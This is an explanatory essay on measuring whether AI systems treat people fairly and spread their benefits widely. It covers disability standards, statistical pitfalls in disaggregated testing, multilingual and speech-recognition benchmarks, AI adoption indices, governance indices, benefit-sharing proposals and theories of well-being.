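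The standard also does not define "comparably" numerically. Organisations must set thresholds for unacceptable risk together with national disability organisations and other experts (12.8.3), so two employers could conform with different thresholds, as they could under IEEE 7000. The committee deliberately focused on processes and intended outcomes. It concedes that precise, testable specifications best support compliance, but argues that the needs of people with disabilities vary too much, and AI changes too fast, for technical precision to work. It plans more precise guidance in later parts. The rules that lack numbers are mainly those on fair treatment. Where a stable specification already existed, the committee used it, so screens, documents and software must meet the relevant clauses of EN 301 549, a detailed European accessibility standard that Canada has adopted.

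### Statistical discrimination

The committee insists on alternatives mainly because of what it calls statistical discrimination, the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average in the data. (Economists instead use the term to mean judging individuals by the average of their group.) The committee argues that collecting more representative data, a common response to complaints of bias, cannot solve this problem because people with disabilities would remain outliers even in perfectly proportional data.

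Suppose 1,000 students sit an exam at home while software tracks their eyes through a camera. Twenty of them cheat, and 15 of those keep looking away from the screen. Ten honest students have a condition that makes their eyes move involuntarily, and nobody else looks away. If the software flags everyone whose eyes wander, it catches 15 cheats, misses five and wrongly accuses ten students, so it classifies 985 of the 1,000 correctly. If it flags nobody, it classifies 980 correctly. A developer who trains the software for overall accuracy will end up with the first rule, which wrongly accuses all ten students with the condition. The data already include these students in the right proportion, and data on 100,000 students with the same proportions would lead to the same rule.

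Giving a group more than proportional weight can change the result. If the developer counted each of the ten students twice, the first rule would have 25 weighted errors against 20 for flagging nobody. The software would then flag nobody, so it would stop accusing these students but also stop catching cheats. A better fix might be to give the software more information, such as whether a student has registered a disability. But students would have to disclose it, and someone with a rarer condition may still look like a cheat. The committee is right about proportional data, but other technical remedies can sometimes reduce the harm. Its own remedy here is to give blind students a real option to request a human proctor, without penalty.

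### How many people a comparison needs

Disaggregated results are only as good as the number of people behind them. Suppose a system is accurate for 90% of the people tested in one group and 85% in another. The 95% margin of error on the gap is approximately

1.96 × √(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies as fractions and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people tested. With 100 people in each group, the margin is about nine points. The data are then compatible with anything from a 14-point disadvantage for the second group to a four-point advantage. With 1,000 in each group the margin falls to about three points, and the tester can be fairly confident that the second group really is worse off, by somewhere between two and eight points. A tester who wants a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of this size needs nearly 700 people per group.

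This is a serious problem for small minorities. With only 100 people in the small group, the margin of error stays at seven points or more, however many people from the majority take part. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) cites an estimate that 170 people in 100,000 have dysarthria, which is impaired control of speech caused by damage to the nervous system. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 17 of them, and a tester would need almost 600,000 users to find 1,000. The tester therefore has to seek these people out, and for a rarer condition there may not be 1,000 in the country.

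A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence when the group is small, and a rule that accepted it would let nearly every system through. A regulator could instead require developers to show that the gap is below, say, five points, but with 100 people per group, even a system with no gap would usually fail that test. No statistical method can make up for the missing people. The Canadian committee partly anticipated this by barring organisations from using a lack of quantifiable certainty as a reason to delay protective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm (11.2.2). The right to an alternative also protects people whose group is too small to measure.

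Small groups raise a privacy problem too. The committee notes that data about disabilities are often so distinctive that they identify the person. If a company with three deaf employees published its software's results for deaf staff, colleagues could easily guess whose results they were. The standard requires both disaggregated reporting and anonymisation strong enough to rule out re-identification. An organisation may be unable to do both for the smallest groups.

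Testers also have to choose how to summarise the results. The gap between groups' scores is easy to understand, but a developer can close it by making the system worse for the majority. Doing so does not improve a worst-group measure, which is the score of the group that does worst. However, that score can be low by chance. If a tester divides users into 20 groups of 100 and the system is actually 90% accurate for every group, the lowest of the 20 scores will be around 84% on average. The tester should therefore test new people from the lowest-scoring group before concluding that the system fails that group.

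### Equal in one respect, unequal in another

Even with unlimited data, a system can treat two groups equally on one measure and unequally on another. In an invented example, a benefits office uses software to flag claims that probably contain errors. Staff check the flagged claims by hand, which delays payment by a month. Disabled claimants must fill in a longer form, so half of their claims contain an error, compared with a fifth of other people's.

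| Per 1,000 claims | Disabled claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Correct claims that the software flags | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of faulty claims missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of correct claims delayed | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |
| Share of all claims judged correctly | 80% | 92% |

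The software's supplier can truthfully say that a flag means the same thing for everyone, even though disabled claimants who fill in the form correctly are four times as likely to wait an extra month as other claimants who do so.

This follows from an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, in work on software that predicts reoffending:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

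Here p is the base rate, the share of a group's claims that contain an error. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that contain an error. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of faulty claims that the software misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of correct claims that it flags. The identity follows from counting claims. In a group with N claims, the software catches p(1 − FNR)N faulty ones. For each of these there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags, and dividing the total number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N correct claims gives the false positive rate. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% at a base rate of 0.5, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% at a base rate of 0.2.

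So if two groups have different base rates, software that wrongly flags any claims cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR for both, unless it catches no faulty claims at all. The office could cut the false positive rate for disabled claimants to 5% by flagging fewer of their claims, but if PPV stayed at 80%, the software would then miss 80% of their faulty claims. For it to keep catching 80% of them at that false positive rate, 94% of its flags for disabled claimants would have to be right, which takes a better predictor than the office has.

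The Canadian standard helps somewhat with the choice by requiring organisations to pick accuracy criteria that fit their risk assessment and capture harms to people who are outliers (11.2.3). The main harm here is a late payment to someone who did nothing wrong, which suggests using the false positive rate. How to weigh an extra missed error against that harm is a moral question that measuring accuracy cannot settle. The office could also address the problem outside the software, by shortening the form. If only a fifth of disabled people's claims then contained errors, all the measures could be equal.

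### Deciding whose needs to test

Before doing any of this arithmetic, someone has to decide which groups and needs to test for. *AI for All* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2023) adapts the user story, a sentence that software teams already use to describe who wants what from a system and why. The paper extracts 23 themes, such as accessibility, bias in data and trade-offs in design, from 48 academic papers and a set of published guidelines. It then provides a story template for diversity requirements, with two conditions. The story must refer to a protected attribute, such as religion or disability, in describing either the person or what the system should do. It must also concern something the project owner controls, since a start-up cannot act on a story about national education policy.

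Four researchers tried the template on two imaginary systems, a face scanner that lets employees into an office and logs their hours, and a voice assistant for hospital staff. They came up with needs that a developer might miss, such as those of a woman whose niqab leaves only her eyes visible, an employee with burns on half her face and a doctor with a stammer. Bano and colleagues also gave the themes, the template and the two cases to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. For the face scanner, its stories mostly concerned familiar attributes such as race, gender and religion, while the human participants also thought of delivery workers and firefighters in heavy uniform. For the hospital assistant, GPT-4 added some points about patients' cultures and beliefs that the humans had not raised.

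This is early work. All four participants were specialists in the field, and nobody built either system, so it is unknown whether the stories would lead to software that works better for more people. The comparison with GPT-4 was informal and is weak evidence about current models. Some of the stories have a doubtful connection to inclusion. In one, the chief executive wants reports on employees' hours off-site, which counts as a diversity requirement because its attribute is labelled "occupation". That report could harm the employee in another story who needs smoking breaks. "Recognise my instruction accurately" has no indicator or threshold, so a tester would have to supply them.

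Later work has made such material easier to produce and use. *Leveraging LLMs for User Stories in AI Systems* (2025) presents a dataset of user stories that researchers generated with language models, and *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* (2025) offers questions for assessing a system. Both could help a team avoid overlooking a group. But a story generated from the point of view of a doctor with a stammer may be wrong about what that doctor needs, so the Canadian committee's requirement to pay people with disabilities to test the system is a better safeguard.

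### Tests across languages

The effect of choosing one measure over another is easiest to see with language, because researchers can ask a model the same questions in many languages. The HealMed Research Team's *HealMed* (2026) is a medical test with 1,000 examples in each of nine languages. Two medical experts reviewed every translation, and the team tested 14 models. It compared six languages with a lot of digital text and data, including English, Japanese and Chinese, with Thai, Swahili and Zulu, which have less. Measured by accuracy, the five proprietary models did only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points worse in the second group.

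However, most of the loss was in Swahili and Zulu, and the models did about as well in Thai as in Japanese and Chinese. The table shows average accuracy across the six sets of multiple-choice and logic questions, calculated from the team's full results.

| Model | English | Zulu | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 78.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 80.9% | 8 |
| o4-mini | 87.4% | 77.6% | 10 |
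| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.8% | 78.6% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8% | 72.6% | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.8% | 49.8% | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.0% | 25.7% | 51 |

Each gap has a margin of error of roughly four or five points, so the order of the top few models means little. But the difference between the last two is far too large to be due to chance. Gemma and Qwen both average about 65% over all nine languages, so a clinic that looked only at the average would see no reason to prefer either. Qwen got 9% right on one set of exam questions in Zulu. That is worse than guessing, so Qwen probably often failed to return a usable answer.

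The translations also affect the results. The experts rated the original machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, yet correcting them shifted models' scores by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. Some of that is chance, but the shifts are about as large as the gaps the team reports for the best models. Someone who tests a model only on machine-translated questions therefore cannot tell whether a low score is due to the model or the translation.

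A multiple-choice test also doesn't check whether a model can write a clear answer in the user's language. When the team asked ten of the models open questions, another AI model gave poor marks to 10% of the answers in English, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. The most common problem was wrong medical terms. GPT-5.4 did about equally well in both sets of languages. These results are less certain, because the team checked the AI marker against medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. It agreed well with them in Thai but hardly at all in Japanese, and its accuracy in Zulu is unknown.

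Other tests find steeper drops. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translate a text through other languages and back, and the score reflects how much of the meaning survives. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 with well-resourced languages and 75.4 with African and South American languages that have little data. The next-best model on the latter group scored 43.7. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that the best open models reach almost 99% in the best-resourced languages, while every model scored between 60% and 69% in the least-resourced ones. Guessing would score 50% on this task.

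*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compared 53 models in 30 languages and found that translation quality closely follows a language's share of the text on the web (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of that share), which runs from 41% for English to 0.0001% for Fijian. Newer models lose less quality in the languages with little text, so the gap in translation is closing. The models did much worse at spotting grammatical mistakes. The best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linguists had picked sentences that were hard for leading models, so this result exaggerates how often a model would miss an error in ordinary text.

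*M-GATE* also shows how a careful test can leave people out. To be sure that every test sentence had a clear right answer, Burkert and colleagues, who work for the language services company RWS, included only languages with a settled written standard, a choice they acknowledge favours languages with institutional support. This excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. Speakers of the excluded languages may well get worse service from AI, but this test cannot detect it.

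Developers have begun to publish such tests themselves. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the document that accompanies the model's release, Anthropic measured the accuracy gap between English and several low-resource languages for the first time. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes three multilingual tests, one of them in 42 languages including Yoruba and Igbo. Anthropic states in the card that output quality varies by language. The charts show average accuracy, but a Yoruba speaker deciding whether to rely on the model would need the figure for Yoruba.

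### Dialects and disordered speech

Testing a system only in the standard form of a language can hide differences in how well it works for speakers of other varieties. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in other varieties. For African American and Singaporean English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on one benchmark and 7 to 20 on another. These figures overstate the effect of dialect, because some of the original answers were lucky guesses and accuracy would have dropped somewhat with any rewording. The effect is probably real, though, since accuracy was also lower on average across the full set of questions. The models tested were small or old by current standards.

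*DialectLLM* (2026) tested whether models can identify and write different kinds of English. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.70 and the much smaller Qwen3 8B about 0.33. The paper argues that a model that cannot tell whether a user is speaking Nigerian or Philippine English cannot reliably understand the request. That doesn't follow, since people often understand a stranger whose accent they can't place. A better indicator would be whether the user gets the right answer.

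For speech disorders, the differences are much larger. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial transcription services on recordings of people with dysarthria. For mild cases, the leading services got 1 to 2% of words wrong, as good as for typical speech. For severe cases, every service got more than 51% wrong. The invented threshold for the city's health line was 8%, so the leading services would easily meet it for callers with mild dysarthria, but no service would come close for those with severe dysarthria. A single figure for "people with dysarthria", or for people with disabilities as a whole, would describe neither group. The Canadian standard calls for disaggregated results but does not specify how finely organisations should divide people with disabilities.

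The recordings contain 732 utterances but only eight speakers, two of them with mild dysarthria and four with severe. More recordings of the same people would make the results for those eight more precise but add little information about anyone else. The study also dates from 2025, and some of the services it tested were older. Still, when every service fails on more than half the words, the conclusion for these speakers doesn't depend on fine statistics. Alsayegh and Masood point out that word error ignores how much a mistake changes the meaning. A service that writes "medication" for "medicine" gets the same penalty as one that writes "celebration". They found that transcripts with many errors sometimes kept the meaning, though the measures of meaning and word error were generally correlated.

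Training a system on one person's voice can do much better. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), researchers adapted an existing speech model to a German speaker whom people also find hard to understand, and brought the word error rate below 10%. This single case supports the idea that someone far from the average may need their own system more than they need greater representation in shared training data. However, the person has to record the training material, which Alsayegh and Masood describe as often impractical or burdensome. A city using this approach for its health line would still need a nurse to answer calls from people who had not made recordings.

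## How can one measure whether AI's benefits reach everyone?

To find out whether AI benefits a whole population, researchers have to include people who don't already use it. A health line that transcribed every accent perfectly would still not help someone without a phone. Researchers also have to measure access, use, gain, and a share in ownership or decisions separately.

A farmer in Malawi has access to a chatbot if she could use it whenever she wanted, which takes electricity, a phone, a connection, enough money and a language the chatbot handles well. She is a user if she asks it something. She gains if her harvest, income or health is better than it would have been without AI. She has a share in ownership or decisions if she owns part of an AI company, perhaps through a pension fund, or if she or her representatives have a say in how AI is developed and used. She could have access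 and never use the chatbot, or use it and lose money on bad advice. She could also gain without using AI herself, if her radio station broadcast a flood warning that forecasters had produced with AI.

### Access

The most complete data on access cover the things AI depends on, such as electricity and the internet. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), drawing on the International Telecommunication Union and other bodies, reports that 89% of people in the Global South (roughly, Africa, Latin America and most of Asia) have electricity and 66% use the internet, compared with 98% and 90% in the Global North. It also reports basic digital skills at 48% in the South and 70% in the North. The skills data cover internet users, so if the 48% is a share of those users, only about 32% of people in the South both use the internet and can find and handle information online.

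Price is also a barrier. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025. That is $240 a year, or 0.3% of an $80,000 income. In the poorest group of countries, where average income is $1,145 a year or less, it is at least 21% of that average. To take 0.3% of a $1,145 income, the subscription would have to cost about 29 cents a month. Free versions exist in most countries, but with limits on use. If everyone in a country can open the free version, the country has universal access by one definition and very little by another. This is one reason the New Delhi declaration's support for "affordable" access is hard to check.

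### Use

Microsoft publishes the broadest index of use, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the estimate starts from anonymised data on Microsoft's own platforms, which the company adjusts for differences in devices and mobile use across 147 economies. Between April and June 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age population used AI, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0%. In the previous quarter, the United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%.

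| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft concludes that the divide in AI use between the Global North and South is widening. The gap has clearly grown in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly moved because use has grown by about a quarter in both groups since early 2025. The South isn't catching up on either measure, but anyone who sets a target for closing the gap has to choose between them.

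Anthropic publishes an index of how much each country uses its chatbot, Claude. The index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 3% of the working-age people and 0.6% of the use scores 0.2. In September 2025, Nigeria scored 0.2 and Singapore 4.6, which means Singapore used Claude 23 times as much per working-age person. Indonesia scored 0.36 and Canada 2.9. India scored 0.27 but had the second-largest total use in the world, so ranking countries by total use would hide how low its use was per working-age person.

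The same calculation works with Microsoft's figures. Let *n* be the North's share of the world's working-age population. Then 28.8*n* + 16.2(1 − *n*) = 18.8, which gives *n* ≈ 0.21. The South therefore has about 79% of the working-age population, and its share of users is 0.79 × 16.2 ÷ 18.8, or about 68%. Dividing 68 by 79 gives an index of 0.86, compared with 1.53 for the North. So most of the world's AI users live in the Global South, even though people there are much less likely to use AI.

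These differences look much smaller than Anthropic's, partly because they are averages over large groups of countries. Microsoft also counts people, so someone who tries a chatbot once counts as much as a programmer who uses one all day, whereas Anthropic counts the amount of use. The larger differences in Anthropic's data therefore suggest that heavy use is more concentrated in rich countries than use in general, though Claude may also be less popular than its competitors in some countries. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that use was still very uneven between countries and closely followed income per head. US states, by contrast, were converging fast enough to reach equal use per head in two to five years if the trend continued.

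Microsoft's estimates are probably weakest where good data matter most. In places where people mainly go online by phone, they depend heavily on the adjustment for mobile use. Microsoft also adjusts for internet penetration, so its finding that use is low where few people are online is partly built into the method. Our World in Data (*Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Russia and Iran are both on Microsoft's list of the 15 economies where AI use is growing fastest, so I'd treat those two entries with caution.

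*Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a statement by the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, puts the share of the world's population that has used generative AI much higher, at 53%. That includes anyone who has ever tried it, while Microsoft counts only people who used it within the period. This can't easily explain the whole difference, because for both figures to be right, about two-thirds of the people who had ever tried AI would have had to go a full quarter without using it. Anyone who quotes "AI adoption" should therefore specify who counts as a user and over what period.

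### Do more users mean more people who benefit?

Suppose, for illustration, that the average user gains $1,000 a year in the North and $100 in the South. At Microsoft's latest rates of use, the gain would be $288 per working-age person in the North and $16 in the South. The North's rate of use is 1.8 times the South's, but its gain per working-age person would be 18 times as large.

Nobody has comparable figures on AI's actual benefits for every country, but studies of particular groups show how much the benefits can vary. According to Dennis and colleagues, the AI systems of early 2025 raised productivity in work that relies on software and helped much less with manual work. A study they cite, by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, followed about 5,000 customer support agents. Those with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices improved by about a third and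 the most experienced agents hardly at all, so AI narrowed the gap in performance. The effect on the pay gap depends on what the employer did with the savings.

In a less encouraging experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and others an ordinary business guide. The adviser made no difference on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by 15% or more, while those who had been struggling did roughly a tenth worse. An index of use would count all of them as successes. Both studies used models that are now old, and a better adviser might well help the struggling owners too, but there is no reason to assume that every user gains equally.

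In public services, AI often affects people who don't use it themselves. If a welfare office screens claims with software, the claimants may never open an AI product, and Microsoft's index would not count them. The Global Center on AI Governance found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries it studied, and only 18% of countries require governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. Without disclosure, researchers can't compare claimants before and after an office adopts a system.

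Rising use is some evidence of benefit, since people rarely keep choosing a tool that does nothing for them. This evidence is weaker when an employer or a public office requires them to use the tool, or when they can't tell good advice from bad. To measure benefit directly, an evaluator would compare similar people with and without the AI system, and report the results separately for those who started out worst off.

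### Who owns AI, and who decides?

Data on ownership are mostly indirect. AI News, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and that a single Taiwanese company makes almost all the leading AI chips inside them. Production is therefore concentrated, but a count of data centres doesn't measure their size, who owns them or where the profits go. A foreign company could own a data centre in Nairobi, for example, and a Norwegian pensioner could own shares in an American data centre company.

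The usual indicator of inclusion in decisions about AI is whether people have a formal way to take part. The Global Center on AI Governance found working arrangements for civil society organisations to participate in AI governance in 36 of 135 countries. Having such an arrangement is a useful minimum, since a government without one is unlikely to be listening systematically. But the arrangement may change nothing, so evaluators would also have to compare what participants asked for with what the government then did.

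### Grading governments

The two best-known attempts to turn global AI principles into measures for countries mostly assess governments. UNESCO's member states asked for a way to assess their progress in carrying out the Recommendation on AI ethics, and in December 2022 UNESCO launched its Readiness Assessment Methodology. UNESCO's staff broke the Recommendation into more concrete indicators, with guidance from an expert group. The questions cover law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technology and infrastructure. According to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*, the assessment tests whether laws and policies are adequate and whether public servants and institutions have the technical capacity they need.

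Local researchers carry out the assessment with the government. In Chile, the first country to finish, a consulting firm under contract to UNESCO completed it in less than a year, according to Índice Latam, which reported that about 50 countries were using the method. India's report, published in February 2026, draws on consultations with more than 600 people from government, universities, companies and civil society, and covers governance, the workforce and infrastructure (Digital Watch). The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) describes progress on data protection and cybersecurity laws, but also fragmented institutions and the lack of a finished national AI strategy. A Cambodian official could use these findings to decide what to work on, but not to tell whether AI had made any Cambodian healthier or better off.

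The Global Index on Responsible AI gives countries a score. Its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, turned commitments such as the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD principles into indicators and hired 135 local experts, one per country, to collect evidence. The second edition, published in July 2026, covers November 2023 to September 2025. The indicators assess AI policy, civil society engagement and "enabling conditions" across five dimensions: AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety.

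The average score is about 35 out of 100. Countries in the Global North average 55, those in the Global South 27 and African countries 22. Norway scores highest, at 74.66. The new edition's most informative change is that it separates having a policy from implementing it. Researchers found evidence of implementation for only 55% of the policies in force, and for 45% in the Global South. In the South, 78% of the policies were non-binding, compared with 42% in the North.

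"Implementation" here still means government activity, such as budgets, oversight bodies, programmes and consultations. Researchers found some activity on AI literacy in 106 countries, for example, but a country can run courses without anyone learning much. Similarly, 52 countries have government-led projects on local languages or cultural inclusion, but that does not mean a chatbot works as well in those languages as in English. The Kyrgyz Republic scores 51.64 and Singapore 45.21, although Singapore has one of the highest rates of AI use in the world. The index was built to assess whether countries protect rights, so its scores do not rank countries by how much people benefit.

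There are still good reasons to grade policies. A government can pass a disclosure law within a year, while incomes depend on harvests, interest rates and much else, so it is fairer to hold the government responsible for the law. Data on outcomes are also scarce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that standardised data for tracking fairness over time do not exist. The next edition of the index could help fill this gap by including, for even a few countries, an outcome that each policy is supposed to change, such as the share of people wrongly refused a benefit. Researchers could then check whether countries with higher scores have better outcomes.

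### What would it take to share the gains?

How much people should gain depends on what they are owed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, not just to have an opportunity to benefit. One of their examples is the obstetric forceps, which an English family of surgeons invented in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than a century to protect their business, while mothers and babies died. In contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

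They give five arguments and consider none sufficient alone. Human rights include a claim to essential goods, which technology is often the best way to provide. Sharing can do enormous good at a small cost. It is unfair that people's prospects depend so heavily on where they were born. AI builds on knowledge, public spending and labour from all over the world, so contributors are owed something in return. Those who profit from unjust global economic rules have a duty to help remedy the injustice.

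The argument from human rights loses its force once people's basic needs are met, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI isn't yet necessary for most rights. The argument from contribution is hard to apply to young children and remote islanders. They reply that nobody can separate out each person's contribution, so the practical solution is to share the benefits with everyone. This seems weak to me, since being unable to measure someone's contribution doesn't show that they made one. They suggest that common ownership of natural resources could fill the gap, but many people reject that premise. They also accept that inventors may deserve more than others, and reject only an exclusive right to the benefits. By their standard, an average gain isn't enough, so a country where 95% of people gain and 5% gain nothing would fail. But they don't yet set a threshold for how large each person's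 gain has to be.

Governments and companies may have other reasons to share AI's benefits. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and geopolitical aims such as winning support for safety rules or gaining influence over a rival. The table shows how each would affect measurement.

| Aim | What would count as success | Who could still be left out |
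|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth | Incomes, health or schooling in poorer countries improve more than they would have without the scheme | The poorest, if only the national average rises |
| Self-determination | Countries can build, adapt and run AI without depending on one foreign supplier | Citizens, if a few officials and companies control it |
| International agreement | Countries join safety rules and keep to them in return for access | Anyone whose government keeps the access for itself |
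| Influence over a rival | More countries adopt one state's AI systems | The users, if the systems do little for them |
| Material benefit for all | Every person is better off | Nobody, but the size of the gain is undefined |

Sharing resources, such as computing power, data and training, does most for self-determination but is slow. Sharing access to AI systems is quicker, though it does little for people without electricity. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) includes a proposal for a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom developers neglect. Companies could also charge less in poorer countries, though customers elsewhere might use software that disguises their location to get the lower price.

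Sharing money avoids that problem, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal from 2019, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The amounts would have to be large to matter. If a company gave $1 billion to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $1.40. Companies would have little reason to keep such a promise once the profits arrived, unless it were legally binding.

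The main objections are that sharing may be unnecessary, politically unrealistic or dangerous. Markets spread AI quickly, as its growth in the Global South shows, but so far they haven't narrowed the gap in use, and no one knows how they have affected the gap in benefits. The objection about danger is more serious, because wider access to powerful models includes access for people who would misuse them. This risk is much greater with sharing models or computing power than with sharing cash or paying for electricity. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with low-risk options such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for health or farming.

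A donor could also use sharing to pressure recipients, for instance by threatening to withdraw a system that a country's hospitals rely on. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) places sharing schemes within existing imbalances of power, especially the rivalry between the United States and China. A country worried about such pressure could track how long its hospitals would take to switch suppliers and how much it would cost.

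## How can one measure whether AI makes people's lives better?

Counting the people who gain from AI requires deciding what counts as a gain. Almost everyone would include a cure or a pay rise. It is harder to say whether a chatbot that people use for company, advice or homework improves their lives, and the answer depends partly on one's theory of well-being.

### Four theories, one chatbot

Suppose a retired bus driver who lives alone starts talking to a chatbot for two hours every evening. He enjoys it and feels less lonely, and the chatbot has helped him apply for a free bus pass. He used to sing in a choir on Thursdays and tells his daughter he means to go back, but he stays at home and chats instead.

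Philosophers often divide theories of well-being, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by what is supposed to make a life go well: pleasure, getting what one wants, or having certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, whether or not one wants them. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed another approach based on capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do and be.

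| Theory | What a researcher would measure | Verdict on the bus driver's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | His mood at several points in the day | Good: his evenings are happier |
| Satisfied preferences | Which of his aims he achieves | Mixed: he gets conversation but not the choir |
| Objective goods | Time with friends, things learned, things achieved | Poor: he has lost the choir and gained no friend |
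| Capabilities | Whether he could get to the choir if he chose to | Fairly good: the bus pass gives him a way there |

Each of the four theories has a problem. If only pleasure matters, it would be fine for the chatbot to lie to him every night as long as he never found out. Preference theorists can object to the lies, since few people want to be deceived, but they have to decide which preferences count. He wants to chat tonight, but he also wants to be someone who sings on Thursdays. If the company designed the chatbot to keep him talking, the chatbot may even have created the preference it satisfies. A list of objective goods avoids that problem, but someone has to write the list, and the user may resent being told that his evenings are worth little. The capability approach respects his choice to stay in. But researchers can't easily observe an option nobody uses, and after a year of chatting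 every evening he may no longer be fully free to go singing, even with a bus pass.

The four theories still overlap a great deal. For example, a chatbot that talked him out of taking his heart medicine would do badly on all of them.

### Measuring people before and after

In 2020 the IEEE, the engineers' body behind the IEEE 7000 design process, published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how AI affects human well-being. It isn't based on a single theory of well-being and covers 12 domains: life satisfaction, affect (moods and emotions), psychological well-being, health, work, education, community, culture, economy, environment, government and human settlements. Some of these concern how people feel, while others are closer to objective goods or capabilities.

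Developers who follow IEEE 7010 start by identifying and consulting the people the system will affect, including those who don't use it. They then choose indicators for the domains that the system could plausibly change, preferably from established surveys so that they have figures for comparison. They collect data before and after release, use the results to improve the system, and repeat the process. The results form a dashboard with no overall score, so whoever decides whether to keep the product still has to weigh, for example, a rise in life satisfaction against a fall in community ties. As a recommended practice, IEEE 7010 gives advice, and it sets no thresholds.

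Comparing users' life satisfaction before and after a chatbot's release can easily mislead. Suppose their average rises from 6.8 to 7.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. If it rises from 6.6 to 6.9 among similar people who don't use the chatbot, perhaps because winter has ended, the best estimate of the chatbot's effect is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. An effect that small is hard to detect. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is typical, a simple comparison needs more than 6,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1.

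There is little public evidence that developers use IEEE 7010. Most publications about it explain the method or suggest where to apply it, and full assessments with data from before and after release are rare at best. Much of *Well-being impact assessment of artificial intelligence* (Havrda and Klocek, 2023) deals with the problem of establishing causes. Time is probably another obstacle, because a company may replace its model before a six-month study of users is finished. Benchmarks take only days because they test a model's answers without studying its users.

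### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

One of the first benchmarks for well-being as a whole came from Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 69% of the questions have a correct answer, and many of those come from existing exams. One asks for the most important prayer in Judaism, and another asks whether stock prices rise before or after the economy does. The rest ask for advice, such as whether to pay off debt or save.

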